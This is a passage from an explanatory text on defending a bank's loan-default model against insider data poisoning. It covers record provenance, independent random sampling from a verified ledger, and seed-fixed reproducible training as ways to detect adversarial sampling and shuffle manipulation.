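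Provenance means a reliable history of where each record came from, who entered or changed it, and when. With it, the bank can keep each supplier's records separate, as FLEA requires, or retrain the model without one supplier's records to see whether the gap shrinks. If one employee supplied all 60 genuine defaulters in the loan example, removing that employee's contributions could reveal their effect. A valid history doesn't show that a record is representative, and all 60 defaulters would have one. The history should also cover records that someone left out or deleted, because a history of only the final training set can't reveal a missing repayer.

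To prevent adversarial sampling, someone independent of the people who supply the data can draw the training set at random from the complete ledger of past loans. The bank should record the random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw. A random draw protects the bank only if the ledger is complete, so the bank should first check the ledger against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as payment records.

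Shuffling needs similar protection against an insider who tries many random seeds. The bank can fix the data, the code and the number of epochs before an independent person supplies the seed. If the software and hardware give repeatable results, a second team can expose a hidden change to the data order by rerunning the training and checking that it produces the same network. To avoid depending on a single seed, the bank can also train several networks with independently chosen seeds and compare their gaps on trusted data.
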